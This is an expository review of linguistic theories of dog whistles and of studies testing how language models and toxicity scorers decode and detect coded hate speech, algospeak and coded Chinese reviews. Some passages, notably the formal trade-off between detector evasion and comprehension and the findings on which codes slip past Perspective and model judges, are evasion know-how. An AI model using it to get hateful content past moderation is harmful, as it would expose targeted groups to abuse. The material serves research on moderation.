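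Quaranto explains coded speech through two practices for using the same phrase. Every competent speaker of American English knows how to use "inner city" for part of a city. A smaller number also know a practice of using it to convey something about black people. Both uses fit the same conversations, so a hearer who knows only the common one notices nothing strange, and a speaker accused of the other can claim to have meant the common one. A hearer must know the narrower practice to receive the coded message, but doesn't have to approve of it. Barbara Lee, who attacked the remark, belongs to the in-group in this sense.

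Intending to dog-whistle is not always enough either. Quaranto imagines a speaker who once learned that "welfare" is a racist code, misremembers it and says "Social Security" instead. This is not a dog whistle, because no group of Americans uses "Social Security" that way. Another speaker says "states' rights" to people who know only British English, and they hear only the ordinary meaning. A dog whistle also fails if everyone present knows both the ordinary and the coded use, because the code is no longer hidden from anyone.

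This account cannot explain how a dog whistle starts, because the first person to use a phrase as code has no existing practice to rely on. Quaranto accepts this limit and replies that one-off hints work differently, through what particular people know about each other. The account is meant to explain why "law and order" could send a similar message when Richard Nixon used it in 1968 and when Donald Trump used it in 2020, even though the audiences and protests were different.

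### The kind of person who talks that way

The usual theory of hints comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that hearers look for a hidden point when a remark seems irrelevant or oddly worded. McCready argues that dog whistles work the opposite way. When George W. Bush brought up the Dred Scott decision, it seemed irrelevant only to listeners who didn't know the code. Anti-abortion activists found it relevant, so Grice's theory gives them no reason to look for a hidden point.

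Henderson and McCready, in *Signaling without Saying*, argue instead that dog whistles mainly carry social meaning, which is what a speaker's choice of words reveals about the speaker. They adapt a signalling game from the linguist Heather Burnett. The speaker chooses a persona, meaning a consistent set of traits, and then a message. The listener tries to work out the persona from the message.

McCready illustrates this with Jill Stein, the Green Party's presidential candidate in 2016, who criticized agencies tied to "big pharma". Being for or against vaccines and for or against corporations gives four possible personas. The phrase rules out the one that favours both, but leaves the other three. Many people online concluded that Stein opposed vaccines, although she had said she thought they worked.

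The listener chooses among the remaining personas with Bayes' rule:

P(p | m) ∝ P(p) × P(m | p)

After hearing message *m*, a listener assigns persona *p* a probability proportional to its prior probability multiplied by P(m | p), the probability that someone with that persona would send the message. In Burnett's original game, everyone knows which personas go with which messages. Henderson and McCready let listeners hold different beliefs about P(m | p), and these differences create the dog whistle.

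Suppose a politician gives a speech about poverty, and the listener considers two personas the politician might have, one that appeals to racial resentment and one that does not. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Listener who knows the pattern | Listener who does not |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the resentful persona beforehand | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that a resentful speaker says "inner city" | 60% | 30% |
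| Chance that any other speaker says it | 10% | 30% |
| Probability of the resentful persona afterwards | 60% | 20% |

For the listener who knows the pattern, the probability rises to (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12/0.20, or 60%. The other listener thinks both kinds of speaker use the phrase equally often, so it provides no evidence and the probability stays at 20%.

The speaker's payoff from one listener *L* is

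U(m, L) = Σ [P(p | m) + ν<sub>S</sub>(p) P(p | m) + ν<sub>L</sub>(p) P(p | m)]

The sum runs over the personas that fit the message. The first term rewards the speaker for getting a persona across. ν<sub>S</sub> is how much the speaker likes that persona, and ν<sub>L</sub> is how much the listener approves of it. With several listeners, the speaker adds up the payoffs from each.

In this example, the speaker likes both personas equally, so only the last term varies between messages. The two listeners are a supporter who knows the pattern and values the resentful persona at +1, and a moderate who doesn't know the pattern and values that persona at −1. Both listeners are indifferent to the other persona.

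| Wording | Supporter | Moderate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Inner city" | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| "Poor neighbourhoods" (no evidence either way) | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| An openly racist statement | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The coded phrase scores highest because it informs only the listener who will like what it reveals. Adding an opponent who also knows the pattern removes this advantage, because that listener contributes −0.6 to the total for "inner city" and −0.2 to the total for "poor neighbourhoods", bringing both to −0.2.

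McCready separates two kinds of dog whistle. An identifying dog whistle only reveals the speaker's persona to insiders. Bush's "wonder-working power" marked him as an evangelical without changing his claim about the American people. An enriching dog whistle also changes what insiders take the sentence to mean, and McCready puts Ryan's "inner cities" in this group. The listener first infers the persona and then uses it to interpret the words. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 90% chance that a resentful speaker means black neighbourhoods and a 10% chance that any other speaker does. If the probability that the speaker is resentful rises from 20% to 60%, as in the table, the probability of the racial reading rises from 26% to 58%.

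White's experiment poses a problem for this two-step process. The congressman who said "inner city families" was a Democrat defending food stamps, which hardly suggests a speaker who appeals to racial resentment, yet the phrase still activated participants' prejudice. Henderson and McCready could reply that White measured support for a policy, not what participants thought the congressman meant. The experiment would then be evidence for the kind of effect Saul describes, but would provide little evidence about decoding.

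### Rules of thumb that hearers can recognize

Breitholtz and Cooper agree that personas matter but think that Henderson and McCready rely on them too heavily. They return to explaining hidden meaning through inference, but replace the beliefs in Khoo's account with topoi, a term from Aristotle for the rules of thumb that make an argument seem to follow. A politician who says "I love freedom, therefore I will lower taxes" relies on the topos that lower taxes bring freedom.

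In their example, a speaker tells two people that "we need to solve the problem with inner cities". One listener applies a topos about poverty and concludes that the speaker wants better social support. The other applies a racist topos and concludes that the problem is lazy, unemployed black residents. The speaker scores 1 for each listener who draws the intended conclusion, so the average score is 1.

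The plan can fail even if the first listener rejects the racist topos, as long as they realize that someone else in the audience will apply it. The first listener then has both messages, worth 1 and −1, which average to 0, and the speaker's overall reward falls to 0.5. This account improves on Khoo's scheme, in which the hearer has to hold the stereotype, because it explains how people who reject a stereotype can still recognize an appeal to it.

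Breitholtz and Cooper also address the problem of substitute phrases, by representing meanings finely enough to separate different descriptions of the same situation. A person can be glad that a glass is half full but sorry that it is half empty, and a topos can likewise attach to "inner city" without attaching to "metropolitan area". They doubt that the boundary between such phrases is sharp, however. A young black woman who worked in a clothes shop recalled her manager saying that her hair was "a little too urban", and "urban", which is close in meaning to "inner city", seems to have picked up the same code.

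A critic could say that this account allows the two phrases to differ but doesn't predict that they will. Breitholtz and Cooper can reply that the difference comes from usage, not logic, because people learn topoi along with particular expressions. But then the explanation needs something like Quaranto's history of practices, and Breitholtz and Cooper leave how topoi and personas interact to future work.

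### What a machine would need

These are theories of human hearers, so their implications for a harm classifier or an AI judge would need to be tested.

If Stanley's 2015 account is right, a machine needs a dictionary that lists the background content of each term. It could then treat every use of "welfare" as derogatory, including the one about the engineering degree. On Quaranto's account, the machine needs a fuller reference work that lists both practices for each expression, the communities that know them and the contexts they fit, but this work would not include a code when it first came into use.

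On Khoo's account, and on Breitholtz and Cooper's, an AI system that judges harm needs a model of what the audience believes. It would have to predict that some readers will connect inner cities with black people, without adopting the stereotype itself. The same post could then deserve different verdicts on different forums. The system could also catch new wording that exploits an old stereotype, if it could identify which phrases bring that stereotype to mind. If Saul is right about covert dog whistles, even a perfect account of what readers infer would miss some of the harm, because that harm lies in which attitudes a phrase activates. An evaluator would have to measure this effect in people, since asking an AI system to decode the phrase would not reveal it.

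Under Henderson and McCready's theory, a machine needs estimates of how often people with each persona use a phrase and how likely this speaker was to have the persona before using it. The glossary by Mendelsohn and colleagues supplies the personas but not these frequencies. Adding an account's history to the prompt could supply the missing prior probability for the speaker, which can matter as much as the phrase. With the figures above for the informed listener, "inner city" raises the probability of the resentful persona from 2% to 11% for a speaker with a good record, and from 50% to 86% for one already under suspicion.

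## Do language models know what a code means?

A language model can only use the codes, stereotypes and habits of speech that it has learned from text. Researchers use three tasks to test what a model has learned. In decoding, the model states a term's in-group meaning when asked. In disambiguation, it decides whether a sentence uses a term as code or in its ordinary sense. In detection, it has to notice coded language in a post when nobody has pointed to a term. Moderation depends on detection, because nobody tells a platform in advance which terms to look up.

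### Stating what a term means

In 2023 Mendelsohn and colleagues tested GPT-3, in a version released before ChatGPT, on the terms in their glossary. They tried 480 variants of the terms, writing some emojis both as characters and as descriptions, and used 12 prompts for each variant. In each prompt they asked either what the term means or what it "secretly" means, and they opened with one of five definitions of a dog whistle or with no definition. One of the researchers read all 5,760 outputs and marked whether each contained the coded meaning.

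GPT-3 gave the coded meaning in 8.5% of outputs when the prompt included neither a definition nor the word "secretly". Adding only "secretly" raised this to 29.6%, adding only a definition raised it to 43.7%, and adding both raised it to 54.3%. For 80.3% of the terms, at least one output was right. GPT-3 had evidently learned something about most of the glossary, but it seldom gave the coded meaning in response to a plain question. The 80.3% is generous, though, because every term had at least a dozen tries and a prompt that hints at a secret meaning makes a lucky guess more likely.

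GPT-3 decoded terms from mainstream politics in 56.0% of outputs, but terms from the internet in only 29.4%. It did worst on transphobic terms and best on homophobic and Islamophobic ones.

Mendelsohn and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, giving GPT-3 a definition and asking it for examples of dog whistles. It produced 153 of the 340 glossary terms, or 45%. The gap between registers was wider here, with GPT-3 producing 69.4% of the political terms and 12.9% of the online ones. GPT-3 could write emojis, but the only symbol from the glossary that it produced was the antisemitic triple parentheses. About a third of the candidates it listed often were not dog whistles. Some were openly stated conspiracy theories, and others were phrases that tend to accompany prejudice, such as "I'm not racist but". *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) addresses the separate problem of finding codes that no glossary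 lists yet. In its task, a system is given a body of posts and a few known dog whistles and must find others.

Newer models decode more, but they still depend on the information in the prompt. In *IYKYK*, De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) studied the vocabulary of two extremist forums, the misogynist Incels and the white supremacist Stormfront. They collected all 19.4 million public posts made up to November 2024 and used a statistical method to pick out 3,050 words per forum that members used distinctively. For each forum, a doctoral researcher in sociology who specialized in its rhetoric then read ten posts containing each word and decided whether it was in-group language. The main criterion was whether seeing someone use the word in a neutral setting would make the expert more inclined to think that person belonged to the group.

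The experts accepted 1,401 words for Incels and 399 for Stormfront. Their standard allowed harmless group slang, so the lists are broader than a glossary of dog whistles. Only one expert labelled each full list. In a trial on 50 words per forum, the experts and one of the researchers agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.76 and 0.79.

For the decoding test, Meta's Llama 3.3, an open model from late 2024 with 70 billion parameters, defined 300 terms from each forum, using four different prompts for each term. The first prompt contained only the term and a definition of in-group language. The second added the forum's name and ideology, the purpose of the research and examples of in-group language. The other two also included either one or ten posts that used the term. Experts graded all 2,400 definitions.

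On Incels, the share of correct definitions rose from 44.7% with the most basic prompt to 90.3% with ten posts. Part of that rise may come from the forum's name and the longer instructions, but the posts clearly helped, and ten helped much more than one. On Stormfront, the best result was 73.5%. Most of the improvement came from a single post, and adding nine more helped little.

De Kock and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how the two groups build their codes. Incels often make new words from a few recurring parts, and the surrounding text shows what the words mean. Stormfront users rely more on acronyms and symbols. One of them signed off with "KLASP", which stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle". Llama 3.3 expanded it as "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount", which was a reasonable guess from context but wrong. Seeing more posts with the same sign-off would not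 have helped the model much.

Examples can also mislead. The word "apache" alludes to a transphobic meme, but all ten posts supplied for it were about actual helicopters. Llama 3.3 occasionally refused to answer because the term was hateful, mostly when the prompt didn't mention research.

Llama 3.3 made some mistakes that would matter a great deal to a moderator. When it translated one incel post into plain English, it turned a word for suicide into "forming romantic relationships" and a phrase for the mass murder of women into "extreme emotional distress or rage". The translation reads smoothly, and nothing in it would prompt anyone to check the original.

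### Telling coded from ordinary use

Knowing what a code means isn't enough to tell whether a given sentence uses it. Kruk and colleagues tested this second step separately, with a prompt that explained what a dog whistle is, named one, stated its coded meaning and listed about ten sentences containing the term. The model had to label each sentence as coded or not and explain why. The test set had only 124 sentences, covering 13 terms and taken from Reddit and the US Congress. Two of the researchers had to agree on the correct label for each sentence.

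To make the labels more reliable, Kruk and colleagues ran the same prompt one, three or five times and threw out any sentence for which the model gave different answers. With this filter, GPT-4 reached a precision of up to 96.2% on coded uses, but its recall fell. Google's Gemini did much worse as the number of runs grew, because its answers varied more. Gemini and Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, also refused some requests. Google's interface blocked outputs about sentences with words such as "groomers", even after the researchers turned off the adjustable safety settings.

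They then used three runs of GPT-4 to build Silent Signals, a collection of coded uses. A keyword search had found about 7 million passages containing a glossary term, 6 million from 45 controversial Reddit forums and the rest from Congress. GPT-4 consistently labelled 16,550 passages as coded from a random sample of over 100,000, covering 298 dog whistles. The share it kept is a poor measure of how often people use these terms as code, because the procedure discards every doubtful case.

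When the researchers checked 400 of the examples by hand, precision was 85.3%, about ten points lower than on the small test set. In some of the errors, the term was coded but had a different meaning from the one in the glossary. For instance, the glossary lists "terrorist" as an Islamophobic dog whistle, but some Reddit users applied it to liberals. Counting such cases as correct raises precision to 89.4%.

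Most of the remaining errors involved passages where the speaker invoked the coded meaning without intending to attack anyone. In 2001 Cynthia McKinney, a Democratic congresswoman, told the House that many Muslims feared the United States would turn its "terrorist campaign" into a war on Islam. She was criticizing the association between Muslims and terrorism, but GPT-4 grouped her speech with speeches that exploited it. On a platform, this kind of error would affect people who object to a dog whistle.

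Silent Signals is a good source of examples, but it is not well suited to testing whether language models know what a code means. It contains only passages that GPT-4 recognized three times in a row, so it has few of the codes that GPT-4 tends to miss. The method also gives the model far more help than a moderation system would have, including the right definition and a set of sentences to compare.

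### Spotting a code without a hint

Mendelsohn and colleagues tested GPT-4 on five messages from their glossary. It explained "cosmopolitan" and "inner city" correctly. It linked a row of heart emojis to the women's suffrage movement but missed that transphobic users had adopted them. It identified "did you see Kyle?", which sounds like the Nazi "Sieg Heil", as a white supremacist signal but gave a false reason. The researchers told GPT-4 in every prompt that the message contained a dog whistle, and every message did, so the test could not produce a false alarm.

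Kruk and colleagues ran a fairer test with 100 sentences. Half contained a coded term, a quarter contained a glossary term in its innocent sense, and a quarter contained no glossary term. After seeing a few worked examples, the models had to say whether each sentence contained a dog whistle and, if so, identify and define it. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| | Is one present? | Which term is it? | What does it mean? |
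|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 64.8 | 33.6 | 29.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.0 | 61.4 | 53.0 |
| Mixtral | 80.0 | 62.7 | 59.3 |
| GPT-4 | 87.4 | 68.2 | 61.9 |
| Gemini | 88.3 | 76.0 | 73.5 |

Scores fall from left to right in every row. Models often flagged a sentence but pointed to a provocative, uncoded phrase, or picked the right term but could not explain it. Without worked examples, GPT-4 scored 85.7 on presence but only 37.1 on meaning. A moderator who saw only its yes-or-no verdicts would have greatly overestimated how well it understood the codes.

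All four models beat the crowdworkers, who had the easier task of choosing terms and definitions from seven options. The crowdworkers were members of the public, so the comparison shows that the models did better than typical outsiders, but not how they compare with experts or insiders.

In a related test, De Kock and colleagues asked seven open models, from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Mixtral families, whether each of 3,050 candidate words per forum was in-group language, and compared their answers with experts' labels. Llama 3.3 did best, with an F1 of 80.0% on Incels and 64.4% on Stormfront. Giving the models the experts' full instructions raised scores by about ten points. Adding posts from the forum made most of the models flag more words, which raised recall and lowered precision, perhaps because the posts tied every word to an extremist site.

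The gap between the two scores partly reflects the share of candidates that were in-group words, which was almost half on Incels and 13% on Stormfront. A program that flagged every candidate would therefore get an F1 of 63% on Incels and 23% on Stormfront. Llama 3.3 improved on that baseline more on Stormfront than on Incels. Recurring word parts also helped on Incels. When the researchers removed 570 words built from seven common pieces such as "-cel" and "-maxx", the best score there fell to 71.0%.

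In another version of the test, the models received a post and had to pick out the in-group words themselves. The scores were similar, but the answers for a given word matched those from the first version only 71% of the time on Incels and 79% on Stormfront. The researchers scored only one target word per post, so wrongly flagging other words did not lower a model's score.

### Coded reviews in Chinese

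The codes in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* are mostly harmless and test a different skill. Chinese-speaking diners sometimes use similar-sounding words to hide a bad review from a restaurant's owner. "Not tasty" is *bu hao chi*, which said quickly sounds like *bao chi*, or "newspaper eat". A Chinese speaker can work out this code on first sight, unlike the coded meaning of "cosmopolitan".

The dataset contains 7,744 Google Maps reviews, 900 of them coded. Five models received a definition and examples and had to identify the coded reviews. Three models from 2025 did best: DeepSeek-V3.2 had an F1 of 0.78, Gemini-2.5-Flash 0.77 and GPT-5-mini 0.74. Two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.56 and 0.46. When DeepSeek-V3.2 also had to name the type of code, it did best on ciphers, which turn the whole sentence into obvious nonsense, with an F1 of 0.74. It had more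 trouble with codes that look like ordinary text, scoring 0.47 on homophones that form a real phrase and 0.42 on emojis.

Real reviews are coded much less often than those in the dataset. When the researchers read 5,391 restaurant reviews in full, they found 19 coded ones, or 0.35%. If DeepSeek-V3.2 kept the same detection and false-alarm rates on these reviews, only about one in twelve of the reviews it flagged would be coded.

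A further experiment comes closer to measuring understanding. The models predicted each reviewer's star rating from the text, then did so again for copies of the coded reviews in which the researchers had either blanked out the code or replaced it with its plain meaning. The table shows the mean squared error, so lower is better.

| Model | As written | Code blanked out | Code decoded |
|---|---|---|---|
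| GPT-5-mini | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.30 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.90 | 1.60 | 1.27 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 did much worse without the codes and no better with them decoded, which suggests that it already understood them. The two small models did better without the codes, so the codes were probably misleading them. GPT-5-mini did better with the codes decoded, though its error was low in every condition. A single detection score would not show these differences.

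The dataset is limited because the researchers found most of the coded reviews by searching for known expressions and adding new ones as they turned up, and because the reviews stop in 2022. Much of the coding also isn't meant to conceal anything. The most frequent code, with 102 instances, swaps one common character for another to sound cute.

### Posts from 2026 and a guide to encoding

*Beyond Surface Forms* tested GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4, the newest models in any of these studies. The researchers collected 1,400 TikTok captions from March to May 2026 and 600 Bluesky posts from the preceding autumn and winter. Two annotators marked every coded expression and found at least one in 44.8% of the posts. They counted any expression whose sensitive meaning the writer had disguised, including talk of sex, drugs and self-harm, so the sample is closer to algospeak than to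 political dog whistles.

All prompts included the same four worked examples. Some also included a taxonomy, a list of ways people encode meaning. The researchers' own version has 11 classes and 33 finer types. It describes methods, such as respelling a word or using its initials, but does not list coded words. The table shows the share of posts each model judged correctly, first for the English posts and then for 800 of the Chinese reviews, about half of which were coded.

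| Model | English, no taxonomy | English, with taxonomy | Chinese, no taxonomy | Chinese, with taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 84.3% | 58.3% | 70.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 83.2% | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 82.8% | 54.9% | 62.9% |

A model that flagged nothing would get 55% of the English posts and 51% of the Chinese reviews right. Without the taxonomy, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 scored barely higher than that on the Chinese reviews, which implies that they labelled most of the coded ones as plain. The older DeepSeek-V3.2 had looked far stronger on reviews from the same dataset, but its prompt contained examples of each type of Chinese code. A model's apparent ability depends heavily on the prompt, and the two tests also used different samples and measures, so they can't show that DeepSeek got worse.

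Two of the four existing taxonomies that the researchers tried made GPT-5.4 perform worse on the English posts than having no taxonomy at all. The new taxonomy raised the share of coded expressions that GPT-5.4 located from 48% to 62%, but lowered the precision of its markings from 79% to 71%. Both changes were smaller for Sonnet 4.6. The researchers recommend this tradeoff for a first screening stage, but advise against automatic removal based on the results.

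For dog whistles, the results by class are the most useful. Some codes follow a reversible rule, such as replacing letters with their positions in the alphabet, as in 88. GPT-5.4 caught 59% of the posts with such codes without a taxonomy and 95% with the new one. In another class, the closest to "cosmopolitan", an existing word or sign keeps its form and acquires a new meaning by convention. Recall for this class rose only from 56% to 71%, the lowest of all 11 classes with the taxonomy. The class had just 128 posts, and the annotators sorted posts using the taxonomy's own classes, which may make the taxonomy look more effective than it is. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a model can apply a rule to a string it has never seen but can recognize a convention only if it has learned it, as Quaranto's account of dog whistles would predict.

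The researchers did not ask these three models to define the terms in Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary. The 2023 decoding figures therefore describe GPT-3 and shouldn't be used as a measure of what a 2026 model knows.

### Training further on forum text

A developer can also try to teach a model the conventions directly. De Kock and colleagues did this with XLM-T, a small model that other researchers had already adapted to social media. They hid words in about 9 million posts from each forum and trained the model to fill them in, without giving it definitions. They then trained the model to classify radical content, using 2,650 labelled English texts mostly from jihadist and far-right sources, and compared it with a copy that had not been trained on the forum posts.

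One task was to rate how urgently a text called for intervention. The unadapted model had an F1 of 64.6%, averaged over the categories. Training on Incels raised it to 68.1% and training on both forums raised it to 66.7%, but training on Stormfront alone lowered it slightly, to 63.8%. The other task was to rate how radical a text was. The unadapted model scored 56.4%, and all three trained versions scored three to four points higher. The largest gain, 5.2 points, came from combining Incels posts with extra training to predict a text's ideology. Scores on French texts improved less, as one would expect, since the forums are mostly in English.

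Posts from a misogynist forum helped a model classify jihadist and far-right texts. De Kock and colleagues take this as a sign that radical communities share linguistic features. It is also a reason to doubt that the gains came from decoding, since incel vocabulary is of little use for reading jihadist propaganda. The adapted model may have learned the tone of angry forum posts more than the codes in them. A separate test on hate speech fits better with the idea that the model learned vocabulary, because Stormfront posts improved detection of anti-immigrant hate and Incels posts improved detection of misogyny.

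### Why models know some codes and miss others

A model could learn a code from people who explain it or from people who use it. Newspapers, academics and civil society groups have written about "law and order" and "inner city" for decades, and Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may simply have memorized such explanations. That would account for its better results on political terms than on online ones. Alternatively, they suggest, its training data may have included extremist writing, as the data for its predecessor, GPT-2, did. They think transphobic codes may have been difficult for GPT-3 because they are recent, because fewer posts from those communities reached the training data, and because users often put them as emojis in screen names and profiles instead of in posts. To find out how a model learned a code, a researcher would have to control whether the training data includes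 explanations of the code or only examples of its use.

The newer tests give some support to both routes but don't settle the matter. Llama 3.3 could define most incel terms after reading ten posts, so seeing how a term is used can be enough when the posts are in the prompt. A public explanation isn't always enough. Llama 3.3 invented its own expansion of KLASP even though the ADL has a page on it, but people outside Meta can't easily check whether, or how often, that page appeared in the training data.

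Developers remove toxic text from training data to stop models from producing it. De Kock and colleagues argue that this leaves models poorly prepared to recognize extremist language. Their experiments are consistent with the argument but don't test it, because they don't compare models that differ only in what the developer removed.

In any case, removal leaves some extremist text in training data. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, searched for it in Dolma, an open collection of about 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that the Allen Institute for AI compiled to train its OLMo models. They drew 200,000 documents at random and asked four language models whether each one met any of three definitions of extremism, one from the British government and two from scholars. A fifth model, GPT-4o mini, rechecked the documents they flagged. Gemma 4, one of the four, flagged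 390 documents, and GPT-4o mini also flagged 217 of them.

Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read 30 of the documents that had passed both checks. Ten were extremist and six were hate speech. The rest included news reports about terrorism and foreign political arguments that were hard to judge out of context. Nikolaev and Mattheis conclude that about half of the confirmed documents were what they were looking for, or roughly 100 in 200,000. At that rate, one in 2,000, the roughly 5 billion documents in Dolma that aren't computer code would include 2.5 million such texts. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, there would be about 250,000.

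The projection is based on one expert's reading of 30 texts. It could be too low, because nobody checked the documents the models rejected. Dolma also isn't the training data for GPT-5.4 or Llama 3.3, though much of it comes from web collections that many developers use.

Nikolaev and Mattheis describe the 30 texts as a mixture of hateful and coded language, so training data does include codes in the writing of people who use them. Nine of the ten extremist texts were right-wing, one was left-wing, and none was jihadist, possibly because platforms remove jihadist material more strictly. A model trained on such a collection would have more chances to learn white supremacist codes than jihadist ones, but the study did not test what any model had learned from it.

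De Kock and colleagues propose that developers build separate models for writing and for monitoring, so the monitoring model can learn from text a chatbot should never imitate.

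## Coded wording and harm scores: misses and false alarms

A language model may be able to explain what "cosmopolitan" means to antisemites and still fail to flag a hostile sentence that contains the word. Platforms act on scores and verdicts, so researchers have to measure those as well as the model's explanations.

### Replacing a group's name with a code

In 2023 Mendelsohn and colleagues tested how Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity scorer, rates sentences containing dog whistles. They took 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech detectors, each with a gap for a group name. They filled the gaps with ordinary group names, slurs or dog whistles, using racist, antisemitic and transphobic terms, and had Perspective score the resulting 7,665 sentences.

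Sentences with dog whistles got lower average scores than sentences with ordinary names or slurs. This was true of all three scores the researchers requested (toxicity, severe toxicity and identity attack) and of all three prejudices.

On average, Perspective rated sentences with slurs as less toxic than sentences with ordinary group names, especially when the slurs were antisemitic. The N-word was an exception and almost always scored above "Black" or "Black people". Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that Perspective may not have recognized some slurs as names for groups, just as it failed to recognize dog whistles.

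Ordinary group names may also have pushed scores up. Hartmann and colleagues recall that in Jigsaw's early evaluations, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic just for naming an identity. Part of the gap between "Jewish" and "cosmopolitan" could therefore come from Perspective scoring sentences too high when they contain "Jewish". The test used only hateful sentences, so it couldn't measure false alarms. Harmless sentences containing the same terms would also have helped to separate the two explanations.

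The sentences were also artificial. Someone who speaks in code to avoid notice has little reason to put the code in an openly hateful sentence, so real coded posts are probably milder throughout and might score even lower. Some substitutions also change the apparent target, so an uninformed reader would see an attack on "bankers" as an attack on a profession. If Perspective estimates how a typical reader would perceive a text, its low score may correctly predict most readers' perception and still miss the attack. The paper reports average scores rather than the share of sentences below a platform's threshold, so it doesn't give a miss rate.

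Nobody will be able to repeat the test once Perspective closes, and Jigsaw won't help users move to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw also retrained the model, so the 2023 scores describe only one version of it. Researchers can still study the Perspective scores that Hartmann and colleagues published for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, but they can't use them to find out how Perspective would have scored a new code.

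### Being understood and avoiding detection

A writer who disguises a message must get it past the detector and still have readers understand it. Fillies and colleagues measured both for algospeak, in which users change the surface form of a message but try to keep its meaning recoverable.

Their formal model has two curves. Let *d* be the amount of alteration. U(d) is the share of people in a given community who still understand the message, and D(d) is the probability that a detector flags it. Both tend to fall as *d* rises. Fillies and colleagues model understanding as

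U(d) ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

Here β is the amount of alteration at which half of the readers have lost the meaning, and α sets how sharply understanding drops around that point. Readers who share more background have a higher β. The paper's central term, Majority Understandable Modulation or MUM, is the level beyond which most readers no longer understand, averaged over messages. MUM marks a limit. The best level for the writer is the one that maximizes

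U(d) × (1 − D(d))

which is the chance of being understood multiplied by the chance of going undetected. Fillies and colleagues expect it to lie typically just below MUM.

To test the model, the researchers wrote 20 English sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and altered each one in seven ways at five levels, for 700 items in total. Seven language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, judged whether each item contained misinformation. In a separate task, the same models tried to restore the original words, so they stood in for human readers as well as moderators.

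Detection fell significantly as alteration increased in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and type of alteration, and understanding fell significantly in 33 of them. The type of alteration generally mattered more than the choice of model.

For GPT-4o-mini, the trade-off between evading detection and remaining understandable can be steep. According to the fitted curves, understanding fell below half before detection did for four of the seven types. Detection fell below half first for only one type within the range tested, and by a margin of less than half an altered word. For the type that escaped detection soonest, half of the statements got through after about 2.7 changes (another table in the paper lists 3.7), but GPT-4o-mini correctly restored only 40% of the altered words after a single change.

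A human reader might get the gist of a sentence without recovering the exact word, so these figures could overstate how hard algospeak is to follow. They also describe readers without inside knowledge. Members of an established group already know its codes and lose little when the wording changes. A dog whistle such as "inner city" uses ordinary words, so the measured trade-off probably has little bearing on it.

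Models also flagged some statements whose altered words they couldn't restore. Fillies and colleagues conclude that a model can detect a message without understanding it. But a detector that reacts to strange wording would probably also flag jokes and harmless slang, and the experiment included no harmless altered sentences to test this.

### Writing the definition into the prompt

If an AI judge can interpret a code but fails to act on it, an operator might try giving it a more detailed rule. Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, tested this on eight open models, using 11,315 tweets about Jews, Israel and antisemitism. Human annotators had labelled 1,953 of the tweets (17%) as antisemitic under the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA) definition, which many governments have adopted.

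One prompt asked only whether a tweet was antisemitic. Another added the IHRA's short definition, and a third also added its list of contemporary examples. The short definition made little difference to most models and slightly lowered the scores of some. The full version helped most models, but Llama 3.1 8B and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model did worse with it than with the short definition. With the full version, QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, more often ran past its length limit before reaching a verdict.

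A prompt that gave the model five steps to follow helped most consistently. The steps included checking for sarcasm, coded language and quotation, and deciding whether the author was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it. Llama 3.1 70B did best with this prompt when Patel and colleagues ran it 30 times per tweet and took the majority verdict. Its F1 was 0.66, 0.09 higher than with the full definition alone. Flagging every tweet would have given an F1 of about 0.29.

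Patel and colleagues then removed one step at a time. All models scored lower without the check for sarcasm and criticism, the check for awareness-raising, or the question about the author's overall stance toward Jews. But most models seemed to do slightly better without the step that told them to compare the tweet with the IHRA definition. These models therefore had more trouble working out how the author was using the words than knowing the definition.

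Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, gave models descriptions of incidents instead of the original posts. They used 4,410 descriptions from the AMCHA Initiative, which tracks antisemitism on American campuses, and 4,522 from the ADL. For comparison, they had GPT-4o write equal numbers of harmless reports about Jewish or Israeli events, such as a folk dance class. The study defined antisemitism in a single sentence and briefly explained each label. The table shows the share of reports that each model classified as antisemitic.

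| Reports | GPT-4o, no definitions | GPT-4o, with definitions | Llama 3.2 3B, no definitions | Llama 3.2 3B, with definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMCHA (all antisemitic) | 93.6% | 93.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| ADL (all antisemitic) | 97.6% | 90.8% | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| Synthetic (all harmless) | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 13.4% |

The definitions made GPT-4o miss more of the ADL's incidents and the much smaller Llama model raise more false alarms. They were more useful for identifying the kind of antisemitism. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 62% to 75% for historical tropes and from 57% to 74% for genocidal expression, both of which often involve codes and allusions, but it barely changed for physical assault. In one incident, someone chalked "Ye was Right" on a campus path, endorsing antisemitic remarks by the rapper Kanye West without repeating them. The model included the historical trope among its labels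 only when it was given the definitions.

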